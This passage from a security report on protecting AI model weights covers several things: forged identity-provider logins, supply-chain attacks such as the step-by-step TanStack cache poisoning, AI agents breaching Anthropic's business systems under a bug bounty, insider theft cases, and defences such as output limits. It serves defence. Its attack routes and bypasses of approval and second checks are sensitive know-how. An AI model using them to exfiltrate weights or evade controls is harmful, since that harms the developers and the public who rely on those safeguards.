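However, the module signs whatever the provider's server sends it, so an attacker who controls the server can get false statements signed. The attacker has to stay on the server to keep doing this, just as malware has to stay on a laptop to keep using its security chip. The module also doesn't help when an administrator adds a second trusted key, and it would not have affected the Entra ID flaw. The Cyber Safety Review Board accepts that ordinary modules may not be able to handle the load of the largest services,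 and asks for isolated storage that serves the same purpose.

Replacing keys regularly limits how long a stolen key works. The board suggests replacing them automatically and often, for instance monthly. If Storm-0558 took its key in 2021, monthly replacement would have made it useless long before 2023. Replacement helps much less against an intruder who is still inside and can steal the next key.

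After replacing a key, a company also has to remove the old one from every list of accepted keys. In Fierce Network's *Identity token management is critical for CSPs in the AI era*, Ryan Galluzzo of NIST advises companies to destroy keys after replacing them and to make sure no copies remain in unsecured storage.

Replacing certificates by hand can also leave the live key outside the identity provider's database. SecurityBrief reports that Mandiant demonstrated this on Microsoft's software for running an identity provider in-house. On some servers where administrators had replaced certificates manually, the database held an outdated certificate, and Mandiant found a way to recover the live key from elsewhere on the machine. A defender who monitored only the database would not have been protecting the live key.

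### Matching logins with the provider's records

A forged statement has a weakness that a defender can exploit, because the provider has no record of issuing it. If $A$ is the set of statements that services accepted and $I$ the set that the provider issued, the forgeries are

$$F = A \setminus I$$

that is, everything in $A$ that is missing from $I$. CISA recommends this comparison for finding forged SAML logins.

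Google makes this comparison before granting access. According to the board, it rebuilt its identity system to record as many credentials as possible in a database when it issues them, so that its services can refuse any credential that isn't there. The board notes that this doesn't work for outside services that rely on a cloud company's identity provider. An AI company's own training dashboard may well be one of these services, in which case the company would have to compare logs after access is granted.

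A daily comparison would come too late to stop a thief who can copy the weights within hours. Worse, it could miss a forgery entirely. If the attacker makes the real provider sign a false statement, that statement appears in both sets of records and the comparison finds nothing. The comparison also needs complete logs, but the SolarWinds hackers switched off logging on some networks, and Microsoft's actor tokens left no record of being issued.

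In December 2025 NIST published a draft, *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), with recommendations for US agencies and cloud companies. According to Biometric Update's *NIST warns token security remains a critical weakness in cloud, federal systems*, NIST warned that weaknesses in protecting, checking and revoking tokens still pose a serious risk.

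### One provider for everyone

After the SolarWinds campaign, Smith advised customers to move all their identity systems to the cloud, "where it can be much more secure". There is a good case for this, since a large provider can afford specialists whom most companies can't. Microsoft repaired the Entra ID flaw for all its customers in three days, while thousands of companies with their own servers would have taken far longer.

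But two years after Smith's testimony, Storm-0558 was using a key stolen from the cloud provider itself. Suppose that 1,000 companies each run their own identity provider, with a 1% chance a year that someone forges its logins. About ten will suffer each year. If they all move to a shared provider with a 0.1% chance, each company's risk falls to a tenth, but when the provider fails, all 1,000 are exposed at once. (The figures are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.)

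The chance of failure also rises as the provider gains customers, because a key that opens 1,000 companies is worth much more effort to steal than a key that opens one. An AI company that joins is exposed to attackers who are targeting the other customers. A spy agency that breaks into the provider to read diplomats' email would also have a way to reach the model weights, even if it had never planned to go after them.

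### A second check at the weight store

A company can keep single sign-on for everyday work but require more than the identity provider's statement for access to the weights. The weight store would keep its own list of authorized engineers, with the public key of a security key that each engineer has registered there directly. An engineer would have to present the provider's statement and also use the security key to sign a fresh challenge from the weight store, which an attacker with only a forged statement could not do.

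*Digital Identity Guidelines*, the NIST volume on signed login statements by Temoshok, Richer and colleagues, sets a similar requirement at the highest of three levels, where users must also prove to the service itself that they hold an authenticator. To protect against forgery, the store must not take the user's expected key from the provider's statement, because a forger could put their own key there.

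The gain depends on how separate the two checks are. If an attacker has a chance $p$ of defeating the provider in a given year and $q$ of defeating the second check, the chance of defeating both is

$$p \times q = \frac{1}{100} \times \frac{1}{100} = \frac{1}{10{,}000}$$

but only if the two are independent. If the same administrators run both, or if an engineer who loses a key can register a new one at the store by logging in through the provider, an attacker who defeats the provider gets the second check almost for free, and the chance goes back towards one in a hundred. The same condition applies to the independent security layers that RAND counts in its recommendations.

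Separation means the company has to maintain another list and remember to remove people from it when they leave, a chore that single sign-on had eliminated. Registration and recovery should happen in person, so someone who loses a key could lose a day's work. That seems reasonable for the small group that needs to read whole weight files.

The provider's administrators also must not be able to bypass the second check. In Azure, as Mollema points out, a top administrator of Entra ID can grant themselves rights over the stored resources, so a check in the company's dashboard would not stop someone who reads the storage directly. It would be safer to encrypt the weights and keep the decryption key in a separately run system that makes the check itself. The machines that train and run the model would still get that key with machine credentials, so an attacker with a forged administrator login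 who can create or borrow one of those credentials can avoid the second check.

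## Case reports: access through suppliers and software dependencies

Attackers can steal machine credentials through software packages or suppliers and use them without going through a login page. Malicious code in a newly installed package can collect every credential on a developer's computer. A supplier, such as the maker of a sales tool, may have standing access, meaning it holds a token that opens the company's systems at any hour.

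One attack can combine these routes. Malware on an employee's laptop at CircleCI, and later at Safe, led to thefts from those suppliers' customers.

### TanStack, May 2026

TanStack is a collection of free software libraries for building web applications. The project distributes them through npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code. When a developer installs a package, npm also fetches the other packages it needs, called its dependencies, and can run scripts they contain, so the developer may run code from people they have never heard of.

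According to CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack*, every TanStack maintainer (someone who can approve changes to the project) used a second factor to log in, and the project had given up long-lived publishing tokens, a common target for thieves. Instead, npm accepted releases from TanStack's automated release job on GitHub, which hosts the project's code. When the job ran, GitHub could issue it a short-lived token confirming its identity, much as an identity provider does for an engineer. Anyone who presented that token to npm could publish as TanStack.

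TanStack's own account, reproduced in traeai's *Postmortem*, explains how an outsider got one:

1. On May 10 the attacker copied TanStack's public code to another GitHub account, which anyone may do, and added malware. The next morning the attacker proposed the result to TanStack as a change.
2. An automated job ran the proposed code to measure its effect on file sizes. Another check waited for a maintainer's approval, but this job did not.
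3. The malware planted itself in a cache, a store of downloaded components that the project's automated jobs share to save time. TanStack had tried to limit the measuring job to read-only access, but the limit didn't cover the cache.
4. About 40 minutes after making the proposal, the attacker emptied it and closed it. The malware stayed in the cache.
5. Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer accepted an unrelated change. This started the release job, which loaded the cache and ran the malware.
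6. The malware took the publishing token from the machine's memory and uploaded its own packages to npm.

Within six minutes, npm had received 84 malicious versions of 42 packages. The real publishing step never ran, because the malware had broken the tests that come before it.

Anyone who installed one of these versions ran the malware. OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), an entry in an open database of software vulnerabilities, lists what the malware looked for, including keys to Amazon's and Google's clouds, GitHub and npm tokens, and private keys for logging in to remote servers. The malware also searched for other packages the victim maintained and published infected versions of them. Paganini (2026), in *OpenAI hit by supply chain attack linked to malicious TanStack packages*, attributes the attack to a group called TeamPCP.

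An outside researcher reported the malicious packages about 20 minutes after they appeared. TanStack had no alarm of its own and admitted in its postmortem that it was lucky the malware broke the tests, since a more careful attacker could have gone unnoticed for hours longer. TanStack then had to wait for npm's staff to remove most of the packages, because npm doesn't let a project delete a package that others depend on.

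No step on this path required a security key. Runtime Verification's *What the TanStack npm compromise tells us about software trust* reports that nobody phished a maintainer or stole a password. TanStack could have required a maintainer to approve each release by touching a security key, and its postmortem lists the lack of per-release review as a weakness. Even then, the maintainer who had just accepted a change would have been expecting a release and might well have approved it.

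### Credentials taken from OpenAI

The malware reached two OpenAI employees' devices. In *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (May 13, 2026), OpenAI describes unauthorized access to a limited set of internal source code repositories that the two employees could open. The attackers took "limited credential material" from these repositories and, according to OpenAI, no other information or code.

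OpenAI saw no misuse of the stolen credentials and found no evidence that the attackers had accessed user data, compromised its production systems or intellectual property, or altered its software. Intellectual property presumably includes model weights, though OpenAI's statement doesn't name them.

The repositories also contained the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its apps. Computers and phones use these signatures to check that an app comes from OpenAI, so a thief with the certificate could try to pass off malware as ChatGPT. That would have made OpenAI the compromised supplier. OpenAI replaced the certificates and told Mac users to update their apps by June 12. It could wait a month before revoking the old Mac certificate because it had blocked new notarization, a separate approval that Macs check for before opening an app.

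OpenAI isolated the two devices, ended the users' sessions, replaced all credentials in the affected repositories and hired an outside forensics firm. A security key would have made no difference, because the malware ran with the employees' permissions.

Sharma, in *The OpenAI TanStack incident shows why EU AI Act deployers need supplier incident evidence*, cautions that OpenAI's statement "matters" but "also has a boundary". Outsiders have only OpenAI's word for what the attackers didn't reach. OpenAI published the statement two days after the attack, and another victim's experience shows that much can still change after that.

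### The credential Grafana Labs missed

Grafana Labs makes software for monitoring computer systems. According to its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026), the malware first ran on the company's build machines at 19:21 on May 11, within about a minute of the first malicious packages appearing on npm. Nobody had to install anything, because the machines fetch packages automatically.

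Grafana Labs replaced the credentials it thought the malware had taken, but missed one. Sixty hours after the infection, an attacker used an automated account called grafana-delivery-bot to change the company's code. Later that day the attacker began copying the repositories, and eventually took all of them, including the private ones. The company discovered the problem almost two days after the copying began, when it learned of a ransom demand, which it refused to pay.

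The company's investigation and a separate one by Mandiant found no sign that the attacker had tampered with the company's software for customers, and the company says nobody got into customers' production systems. But on May 13, the day of OpenAI's statement, Grafana Labs also believed that it had replaced everything. That doesn't show that OpenAI missed something too, but a finding of "no evidence of misuse" is much more reliable after a month than after two days.

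The bot could not log in with a security key, because a person has to touch the key. A company can give every employee a key and still have hundreds of automated accounts that can't use one, some of which can read more code than any one engineer.

### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Drift, owned by the sales software company Salesloft, is a chat tool that companies put on their websites. Many of them connect it to their Salesforce customer database so that it can save new contacts. An administrator approves the connection once, and Drift receives a long-lived token that gives it access to the database.

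In August 2025, attackers stole tokens from Drift that gave access to its customers' Salesforce accounts, and used them to copy data. Google's threat researchers dated the activity from August 8 to at least August 18 and estimated that it could have affected more than 700 organisations. The attackers searched the copied data for passwords and cloud access keys, which people sometimes paste into support requests. On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's tokens for Salesforce.

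Drift was the genuine app, and customers had approved it for a good reason. This theft didn't require a mistake by anyone at the customer, unlike the phone campaign that reached Google's Salesforce database that summer.

The administrator may have used a security key when approving the connection, but the approval could have been years old by the time of the theft, and the token worked without another login. Salesloft later said that the attackers had been in its GitHub account between March and June, and had then obtained the tokens from Drift's cloud systems. It did not explain how they first got into the GitHub account, so a security key might have stopped them there. However, Salesloft's customers had no control over logins at Salesloft.

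Cloudflare was one of those customers. Its security keys had stopped the 2022 phishing campaign, but they didn't protect the support cases it kept at Salesforce. Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen data and replaced them all, though it had seen no suspicious use. The attackers also tried a stolen Drift token at Okta, but failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved network addresses.

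### Cathedral and Anthropic, October 2026

Cathedral is a security startup founded by former members of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency. In October 2026 it told Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, that it had got into the company's internal systems. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* that AI agents got in through third-party software in under 12 hours.

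The fullest account is 凤凰网科技's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese article based on the Washington Post's reporting. Cathedral, an AI startup, was working under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for finding flaws. Its agents exploited flaws in commercial software that Anthropic and other companies use for administration and sales. They reached meeting notes, salary and job offer details, and internal Slack conversations about advanced models.

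Anthropic confirms that Cathedral entered a limited part of its sales, personnel and IT systems. It says these contained some business contacts and basic user account records, and that Cathedral did not reach customers' conversations with Claude, the code of its AI systems or the model weights. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, "and we shut off their access the same day". Anthropic also switched off the affected software until the suppliers confirmed a fix, and has no evidence that anyone else used the flaws.

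The two companies disagree about what the test means:

- Cathedral's draft report describes a serious mismatch between new methods of attack and the defences around some of America's most vulnerable technology. It calls the result a warning to US companies that weaknesses in ordinary business software can endanger even the most advanced organisations.
- Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the consequences for national security, breaking some of the programme's rules and failing to disclose everything it did inside. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to an absolute minimum, as good research practice requires.

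Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, read the report at the Post's invitation. He thinks the researchers found significant problems and that Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better, though he considers outside apps with access to company systems a hard problem for everyone.

None of these accounts mentions a phished or stolen login. The agents got in through flaws in the software, so they probably never had to get past a security key. Cathedral hasn't named the products, for security reasons, so outsiders can't check this.

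According to Anthropic, Cathedral spent days attacking Anthropic's own software without success before turning to the business tools. If so, the 12 hours may not include the failed attempts. The episode would also be another direct observation, after Storm-0558, of an attacker changing route to reach the same target. It can't show that strong login causes such a change, because the obstacle was Anthropic's software rather than its login page.

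The separation between the business systems and the weights is the most reassuring part of this case, if Anthropic's account is right. But an attacker could still use the business data. Salaries and meeting notes would help someone choose an engineer to bribe or impersonate, and people sometimes paste access keys like those the Drift attackers were looking for into internal chats.

### Waiting before installing a new version

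After an earlier attack through a package called Axios, OpenAI had begun adding defences against malicious packages. One was a minimum release age, a setting that makes a computer refuse package versions released too recently. Another was software that checks where new packages come from. The two infected devices had not yet received the new settings, which OpenAI says would have prevented the download.

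That is easy to believe. If a company waits for a time $w$ and somebody discovers the malware after a time $d$, the company avoids it when

$$d < w$$

provided that the registry has removed the package or the company has heard the warning by then. For TanStack, $d$ was about 20 minutes. A wait of a single day would have been ample, while Grafana Labs' machines, which took the package within a minute or so, had no chance.

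The same delay would not have stopped the tampered SolarWinds update, which left back doors open for months. The delay also works only if somebody else examines the package first. Malware written for one AI company could stay inactive on every other machine, which would make $d$ very long.

Delaying updates is also risky, because a new version may fix a flaw that attackers are already exploiting. Attackers now exploit new flaws too quickly for a week's delay to be safe. A company needs a way to install urgent fixes without the delay, and someone has to inspect them.

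Developers can also stop packages from running scripts during installation. OSV suggests this as a temporary measure, and it would have kept the TanStack malware from starting. But an attacker can instead put malicious code in the library itself, where it runs when the developer uses the library. Keeping valuable credentials off machines that install outside code is more dependable, because malware there has little to steal.

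### Build provenance

A developer who downloads a package would like to know that it came from the project whose name it bears. Build provenance is a signed record of where and how an automated system made the package. Leaving out some formatting, the record is

$$p = \text{Sign}_{k}\big(\text{SHA-256}(\text{package}),\, r,\, b,\, c\big)$$

where $r$ is the project's code repository, $b$ the automated job that built the package, $c$ the version of the source code, and $k$ a signing key that a certificate ties to that job for a few minutes. If someone alters the package afterwards, its fingerprint no longer matches the record. If a thief steals a maintainer's password and publishes from a laptop, the thief can't produce a record that names the project's release job.

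The malicious TanStack packages carried valid provenance, which CybelAngel calls the first documented case of this on npm. The malware ran inside the real release job and had the token the job uses to prove its identity, so it could get a genuine signature. The provenance record correctly named TanStack's repository and release job, but it couldn't show that the job was running somebody else's code.

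Provenance is evidence of where a package came from, and Runtime Verification warns against treating it as evidence of what the package does. It is still useful because it rules out the simpler attack with a stolen password and helps investigators find the job that made a bad package. TanStack is considering a stricter version that would flag a release made at an unexpected step of the job, which would have caught this malware because it published during the tests.

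A stronger check is to build the package twice, on separately run machines, and compare the results. If $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the fingerprints of the two packages, a difference

$$h_1 \ne h_2$$

means that at least one machine added something. The TanStack malware included a large file that was not in the project's source code, so a clean second machine would have produced a different package. Many projects can't use this check yet, because even two honest builds of their software differ in small details such as the time of the build. An AI company could reasonably start with the few programs that run on the machines holding its weights.

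### Short-lived and narrow machine credentials

Grafana Labs missed one credential, and most companies would probably do no better. Suppose that malware may have seen 500 credentials, and that for each one there is a 0.5% chance that the staff overlook it. (The numbers are invented.) The chance of overlooking at least one is

$$1 - (1 - 0.005)^{500} \approx 92\%$$

Nobody has to remember to revoke a credential that expires automatically. The attacker first used Grafana Labs' missed credential 60 hours after the infection. A credential that lasted one hour would have expired by then. The company has since set up a token broker, a service that gives each automated job a short-lived credential with narrow permissions when the job needs it. Each repository had to move to this system before it could resume normal work after the incident.

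TanStack already had short-lived credentials, but they didn't help because malware on the machine used the token as soon as GitHub issued it.

Malware in a dependency can do whatever the job running it is allowed to do, so narrow permissions limit the damage. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that a compromised release job can create publishing credentials for every package tied to its repository, which is how one job published 42 infected packages. A training job at an AI company needs to save the weights of the model it is training, but it rarely needs to read another model's weights, and it shouldn't be able to send files to an outside account or create new credentials.

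A machine's credential is easier to restrict by location than a person's. An engineer may log in from home, a hotel or an airport, but a training job always runs in the same data centre. The company can refuse the job's credential everywhere else, as Okta did with Drift's token, so a thief who copies it must find a way to use it from inside that data centre.

### Suppliers' access to the weights

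RAND's recommendations for SL3 include giving no third-party service access to the weights. A theft like the one at Drift could then still expose an AI company's contacts and support requests, but none of the stolen tokens would give access to the weight store.

The rule also means the company doesn't have to judge a supplier's security, which it isn't well placed to do. That security can be excellent when the company signs the contract and poor two years later, and the company may hear of a break-in only after the supplier does. Refusing suppliers access to the weights works regardless of how good their security is. However, the company must then build or run for itself any tool that works directly on the weights, such as a program that tests or compresses them.

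The rule's requirements are less clear for a company that rents its servers. The cloud provider's staff and systems may be able to reach anything stored there, and so might an outsider who finds a flaw like the one in Entra ID. Encryption with a key that the provider doesn't hold protects the stored files but not the weights in use. Protecting the weights is even harder if a state can compel the provider to help or place its own people there.

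A company that keeps out third-party services can still let in third-party code. A library that runs on the training cluster has the permissions of the job that loads it, even though its author has no account at the company and no contract with it. The company therefore needs to inspect software on the cluster much more strictly than software on its office laptops, and to block the cluster's internet connections wherever it can.

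Suppliers can also expose a model without exposing its weights. *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Cybersecurity Supply Chain Breach* (2026), a post by the IT services firm Leading IT, reports that unauthorised people began using Claude Mythos, then a restricted model, on the day Anthropic announced it. They reportedly guessed a web address and used a contractor's access and a supplier's poorly secured systems. If this secondhand account is right, they could send requests to the model but not copy it, and Anthropic could end their access. If they had copied the weights from a supplier that held them, Anthropic could not have stopped them from using the model.

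## Case reports: insiders with valid access

An employee who decides to steal from an AI company can use their own security key, on a company laptop, with permissions the company granted on purpose. Every check in the WebAuthn login correctly passes, because a login confirms who someone is and cannot test what they intend to do. Defenders will find no stolen token or forged statement afterwards. If the employee's job includes reading a file, opening it is normal work until a copy leaves the company.

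Recent cases at Google, xAI and OpenAI give some idea of how this happens. A criminal court has found theft only in the Google case, and none of the three is a proven theft of frontier model weights.

### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on the software that runs its supercomputing data centres, so he had permission to read confidential material about them. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Google logged file transfers, monitored some of the data leaving its network, and required two-factor login for every work account. Google had introduced security keys for all staff two years before he arrived.

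On May 21, 2022, Ding began uploading Google's files to a personal cloud account. He copied their contents into the Notes app on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those. Prosecutors say this helped him avoid immediate detection, presumably because the monitoring software treated each PDF as a new document instead of a known confidential one. The uploads went on for almost a year. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* gives the government's final count as 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages.

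Within a month of the first upload, a Chinese start-up was emailing Ding about a job as its chief technology officer. He later founded his own company in Shanghai. According to the indictment, he did not tell Google about either.

Google noticed a problem only in December 2023, when Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account while he was in China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted every copy. Google suspended his network access three weeks later, after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as a chief executive. It then searched the activity logs it had kept throughout and found the earlier uploads, 19 months after they began.

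Google's staff also checked the cameras at the office entrance and found that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge on three days when Ding was in China, to make it look as though he was at work. The colleague said Ding had asked for the favour.

#### The verdict and the sentence

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, as the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* announced. Reuters' *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* reports that Judge Vince Chhabria later upheld the theft verdict but overturned the espionage convictions because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, as the charge requires.

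Chhabria reasoned that the evidence merely suggested that by late 2023 Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (quoted in MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). Ding's lawyer had argued at trial that his client never used, passed on or tried to sell the documents (Bloomberg Government, *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*, 2026).

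On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. The sentence also includes nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Ding is appealing, and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that the US State Department has sanctioned his business network.

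The stolen documents described Google's chips, servers and the software that coordinates them. They would help someone build a data centre for training models, but they didn't contain a model. Pasting into a notes app, as was done here, would not work for a terabyte of weights.

The case still shows the risk of relying on logs. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the court's ruling called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Even so, the uploads went on for a year, and nobody noticed for another seven months. The engineer might have gone undetected for longer if he hadn't appeared in front of a room of investors.

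### xAI's suit against a former engineer

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the developer of the Grok models, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in August 2025. What follows is xAI's account. According to PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT beating technology*, Li was one of about 20 initial engineers and had "access to and responsibility for components across the entirety of xAI's technology stack". The complaint alleges that he uploaded proprietary data to personal storage on July 25, 2025, and resigned three days later to join OpenAI.

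xAI also accuses Li of covering his tracks. Business Today's *Elon Musk's xAI sues former engineer over leaking Grok secrets* (2025) lists deleted browser history and system logs, and files that he allegedly renamed and compressed. Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reports xAI's claim that Li admitted the theft in writing, with a criminal lawyer present. That would be strong evidence if the document says what xAI says it does, but a company's description of a confession in its own lawsuit is still an allegation.

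Judge Lin dismissed xAI's separate suit against OpenAI in February 2026 and then dismissed an amended version. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* quotes the judge as calling the recruiting steps xAI complained about, such as asking a candidate about past projects, a "routine" part of hiring. Those rulings concern OpenAI's conduct and don't settle whether Li took anything.

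The alleged three days would leave a defender little time, since most companies take longer than that to review an unusual upload. Until the resignation arrives, the person is a trusted early employee with access to nearly everything. Small AI companies often start by giving employees such broad access because twenty people can't divide the work so that each sees only part of it. They later have the unpleasant task of taking permissions away from their most senior engineers.

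### The recording device at OpenAI

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, on October 9. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) describes the evidence in the criminal complaint, including camera footage of him near the room on several dates, though he was not authorized to enter it or attend meetings there.

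The room had no camera when the device was planted. OpenAI then added one, and according to the FBI it recorded Alfozan entering and checking behind the television. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) also reports that, according to the complaint, he had used an office productivity tool to ask repeatedly about building addresses, meeting rooms and calendars. Any employee might ask about these things, and a login system would rightly have let him do so.

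Prosecutors charged him with one offence, intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. He pleaded not guilty on November 6, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026). His trial is set for January 20, according to Constantin's *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (2026).

Whether a foreign government was involved is in dispute. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports prosecutors' allegations that Alfozan was in contact with the Saudi royal family and that a Saudi military official bought plane tickets for his wife and baby. His lawyer says the official is the wife's brother-in-law. The lawyer also says Alfozan's own one-way ticket was "prepaid", according to *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'* (Forlini, 2026). The complaint doesn't explain what he might have wanted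 to do with any recordings, and he is not charged with espionage.

OpenAI says it has no indication that he improperly accessed or took model weights, source code or customer data. A microphone couldn't have collected weights, but it could have recorded people discussing who has access to them, which system is causing trouble and when that system will move. That information would be useful to a thief, and the device could have captured it without passing any login.

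### Employees who sell access

An outsider can also recruit someone who already works at the company. In the Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged*, prosecutors accused Ahmad Abouammo and Ali Alzabarah of passing private information about users to Saudi officials while working at Twitter. Some of those users were dissidents and critics of the Saudi government, according to the Department's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*. A jury convicted Abouammo in August 2022. Alzabarah left for Saudi Arabia before the charges, so he has not been tried.

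Criminal gangs also recruit insiders. In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed overseas support workers to copy customers' data, then demanded $20 million to keep quiet. The workers needed to see customers' records to do their jobs. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike confirmed it had dismissed an employee who shared pictures of a computer screen with outsiders. Hackers told reporters they had agreed to pay the employee $25,000 and had received single sign-on cookies. CrowdStrike said nobody had breached its systems, and the hackers conceded it had already cut off the employee's access when they got the cookies.

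Pictures of a screen are a real danger for passwords, network diagrams and names. They are useless for copying weights. If a screen shows 5,000 bytes, a one-terabyte model would fill

$$\frac{10^{12}}{5 \times 10^{3}} = 200\ \text{million screens}$$

Selling session data is more serious, because a session cookie gives the buyer what an infostealer would, with no malware for security software to find, and the employee can supply a fresh one every morning. Even if the company binds the session to the laptop, the employee can let the buyer control the laptop remotely and touch the security key on request. All countermeasures that require a person to act depend on that person being loyal to the company.

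### Workers hired under false identities

North Korea has placed thousands of IT workers in remote jobs abroad, mostly to earn money for the state. A worker applies with a stolen or borrowed identity, often an American's. The company sends a laptop to an address in the United States, where an accomplice keeps it running alongside many others, and the worker controls it from abroad. In July 2025 a US court sentenced one such accomplice, Christina Chapman of Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison. According to the Justice Department, the scheme she helped had placed workers at 309 US companies.

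At least one victim was a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. In June 2025 the Justice Department said that someone overseas had used a remote worker's laptop to open the contractor's export-controlled files. The files contained technical data, and the department did not mention model weights.

A security key gives little protection here because it only ties each login to the original registration. If the company mails the key to the accomplice along with the laptop, it has registered an impostor's key under a real person's name. Each later login then correctly confirms that the same impostor has returned. Requiring a touch on the key doesn't help, because it only proves that someone is next to the laptop, and the accomplice is paid to be there.

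Interviews and background checks don't reliably catch impostors. KnowBe4, which trains other companies' staff to recognise attacks, disclosed in July 2024 that it had hired a North Korean worker after four video interviews and a background check. The check came back clean because the worker had stolen a real person's identity. KnowBe4's security team noticed only because the worker's new laptop started loading malware soon after it arrived. An impostor who did the job well for a year would have given the team much less to notice.

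The obvious remedy is to meet new employees in person, check their faces against an identity document, and then hand over the laptop and security key. This is expensive for a company with thousands of remote staff, but limiting it to the few dozen people who can access the weights reduces the cost to a plane ticket each. It does not stop insiders who use their real identity, as Ding did.

### Fewer people with access

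Since nobody can read intentions, a company has to limit what any one person can do. The cheapest step is to reduce the number of people who have access at all. Suppose that each has a probability $p$ of turning against the company in a given year, independently of the others. With $n$ people, the chance of at least one insider is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If $p$ is one in a thousand, a company that gives access to 1,000 people has a 63% chance of at least one insider in a year. With 50 people the chance is about 5%. (The value of $p$ is invented, and a state that recruits deliberately would go looking for the likeliest person among the 50, so the real chance could be a good deal higher.)

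Most staff who lose access to the weights this way don't need it. Someone building a customer dashboard or writing safety tests needs to send requests to the model, but can do that without permission to read the weights file. Engineers who maintain storage and training machines are harder cases. They may never need to open the weights, but they often have administrator rights that would let them.

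### Two people for each sensitive action

With multiparty authorization, an engineer who wants to copy weights to another cluster files a request, a second engineer reviews it, and the storage system releases the files only after both have signed their approval with their own keys. The system has to enforce this rule because an insider can ignore a written policy.

Requiring a second person's approval helps a lot if that person is honest and pays attention. An insider then has to recruit a colleague, which is risky because anyone who refuses may report it. The company can make recruitment harder by having the system choose the approver. If the system picks at random from 49 colleagues and one is an accomplice, the request reaches the accomplice about 2% of the time. Otherwise, an uninvolved colleague sees a strange request.

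Colleagues often do each other favours, though. The colleague who scanned Ding's badge did it three times, and there is no indication in the indictment that this person knew about the stolen files. Someone willing to do that might also approve a storage request from a friend in a hurry. An attacker can also deceive honest approvers, as at Bybit, so approvers need to see the request on a separate device and have enough time to think about it.

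The approval rule also has to cover actions that would let someone get around it. An administrator who can add an approver, create an account or install software on the machines that hold the weights without a second person's approval can use that power to steal the weights alone. Code changes are the easiest of these actions to overlook. An engineer can hide a copying routine in a long and otherwise useful change to the training software, and if a reviewer skims the change and approves it, the routine can copy the weights without anyone having to request access to them.

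### Interfaces that don't hand over the file

Most legitimate work with model weights doesn't require a copy of them. For example, a researcher may want to know how the model scores on a test or how it behaves after more training. A restricted interface can run the request on a machine inside the protected environment and return only the result, without ever giving the researcher permission to read the weight file.

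How much this protects the weights depends on which requests the interface accepts. An interface that offers only twenty fixed operations leaves little room for theft, but researchers dislike it because new research usually needs an operation that isn't on the list. If the interface lets them run any program they like next to the weights, the program can read the weights and send them out a few at a time, labelled as test results. It is nearly impossible for the people checking those results to recognise a slice of the model among ordinary figures. An interface flexible enough for research therefore also needs a limit on how much data can come out.

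### Output limits

Model weights are large, and an output limit turns their size into a defence. RAND's figures for SL3 include a rate of 400 kilobytes an hour. If a thief used that allowance every hour of the year without anyone noticing, the total would be

$$400\ \text{KB} \times 8{,}760\ \text{hours} \approx 3.5\ \text{GB}$$

which is 0.35% of a one-terabyte model. A full copy would take about 285 years, and a small fraction of the weights is of little use without the rest.

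However, a thief doesn't need a perfect copy. Developers often shrink a model by storing each number less precisely, which usually lowers its quality somewhat but leaves it working. Using 4 bits per number instead of 16 would cut a one-terabyte model to 250 gigabytes. At 400 kilobytes an hour, transferring the smaller copy would still take 71 years, and the model would be obsolete by then.

Now suppose that the company sets its limit per person. It gives 50 accounts an allowance of one gigabyte a month each, which sounds modest. Together they can take

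$$50 \times 1\ \text{GB} \times 12 = 600\ \text{GB a year}$$

or more than two compressed copies. The first would be complete after five months.

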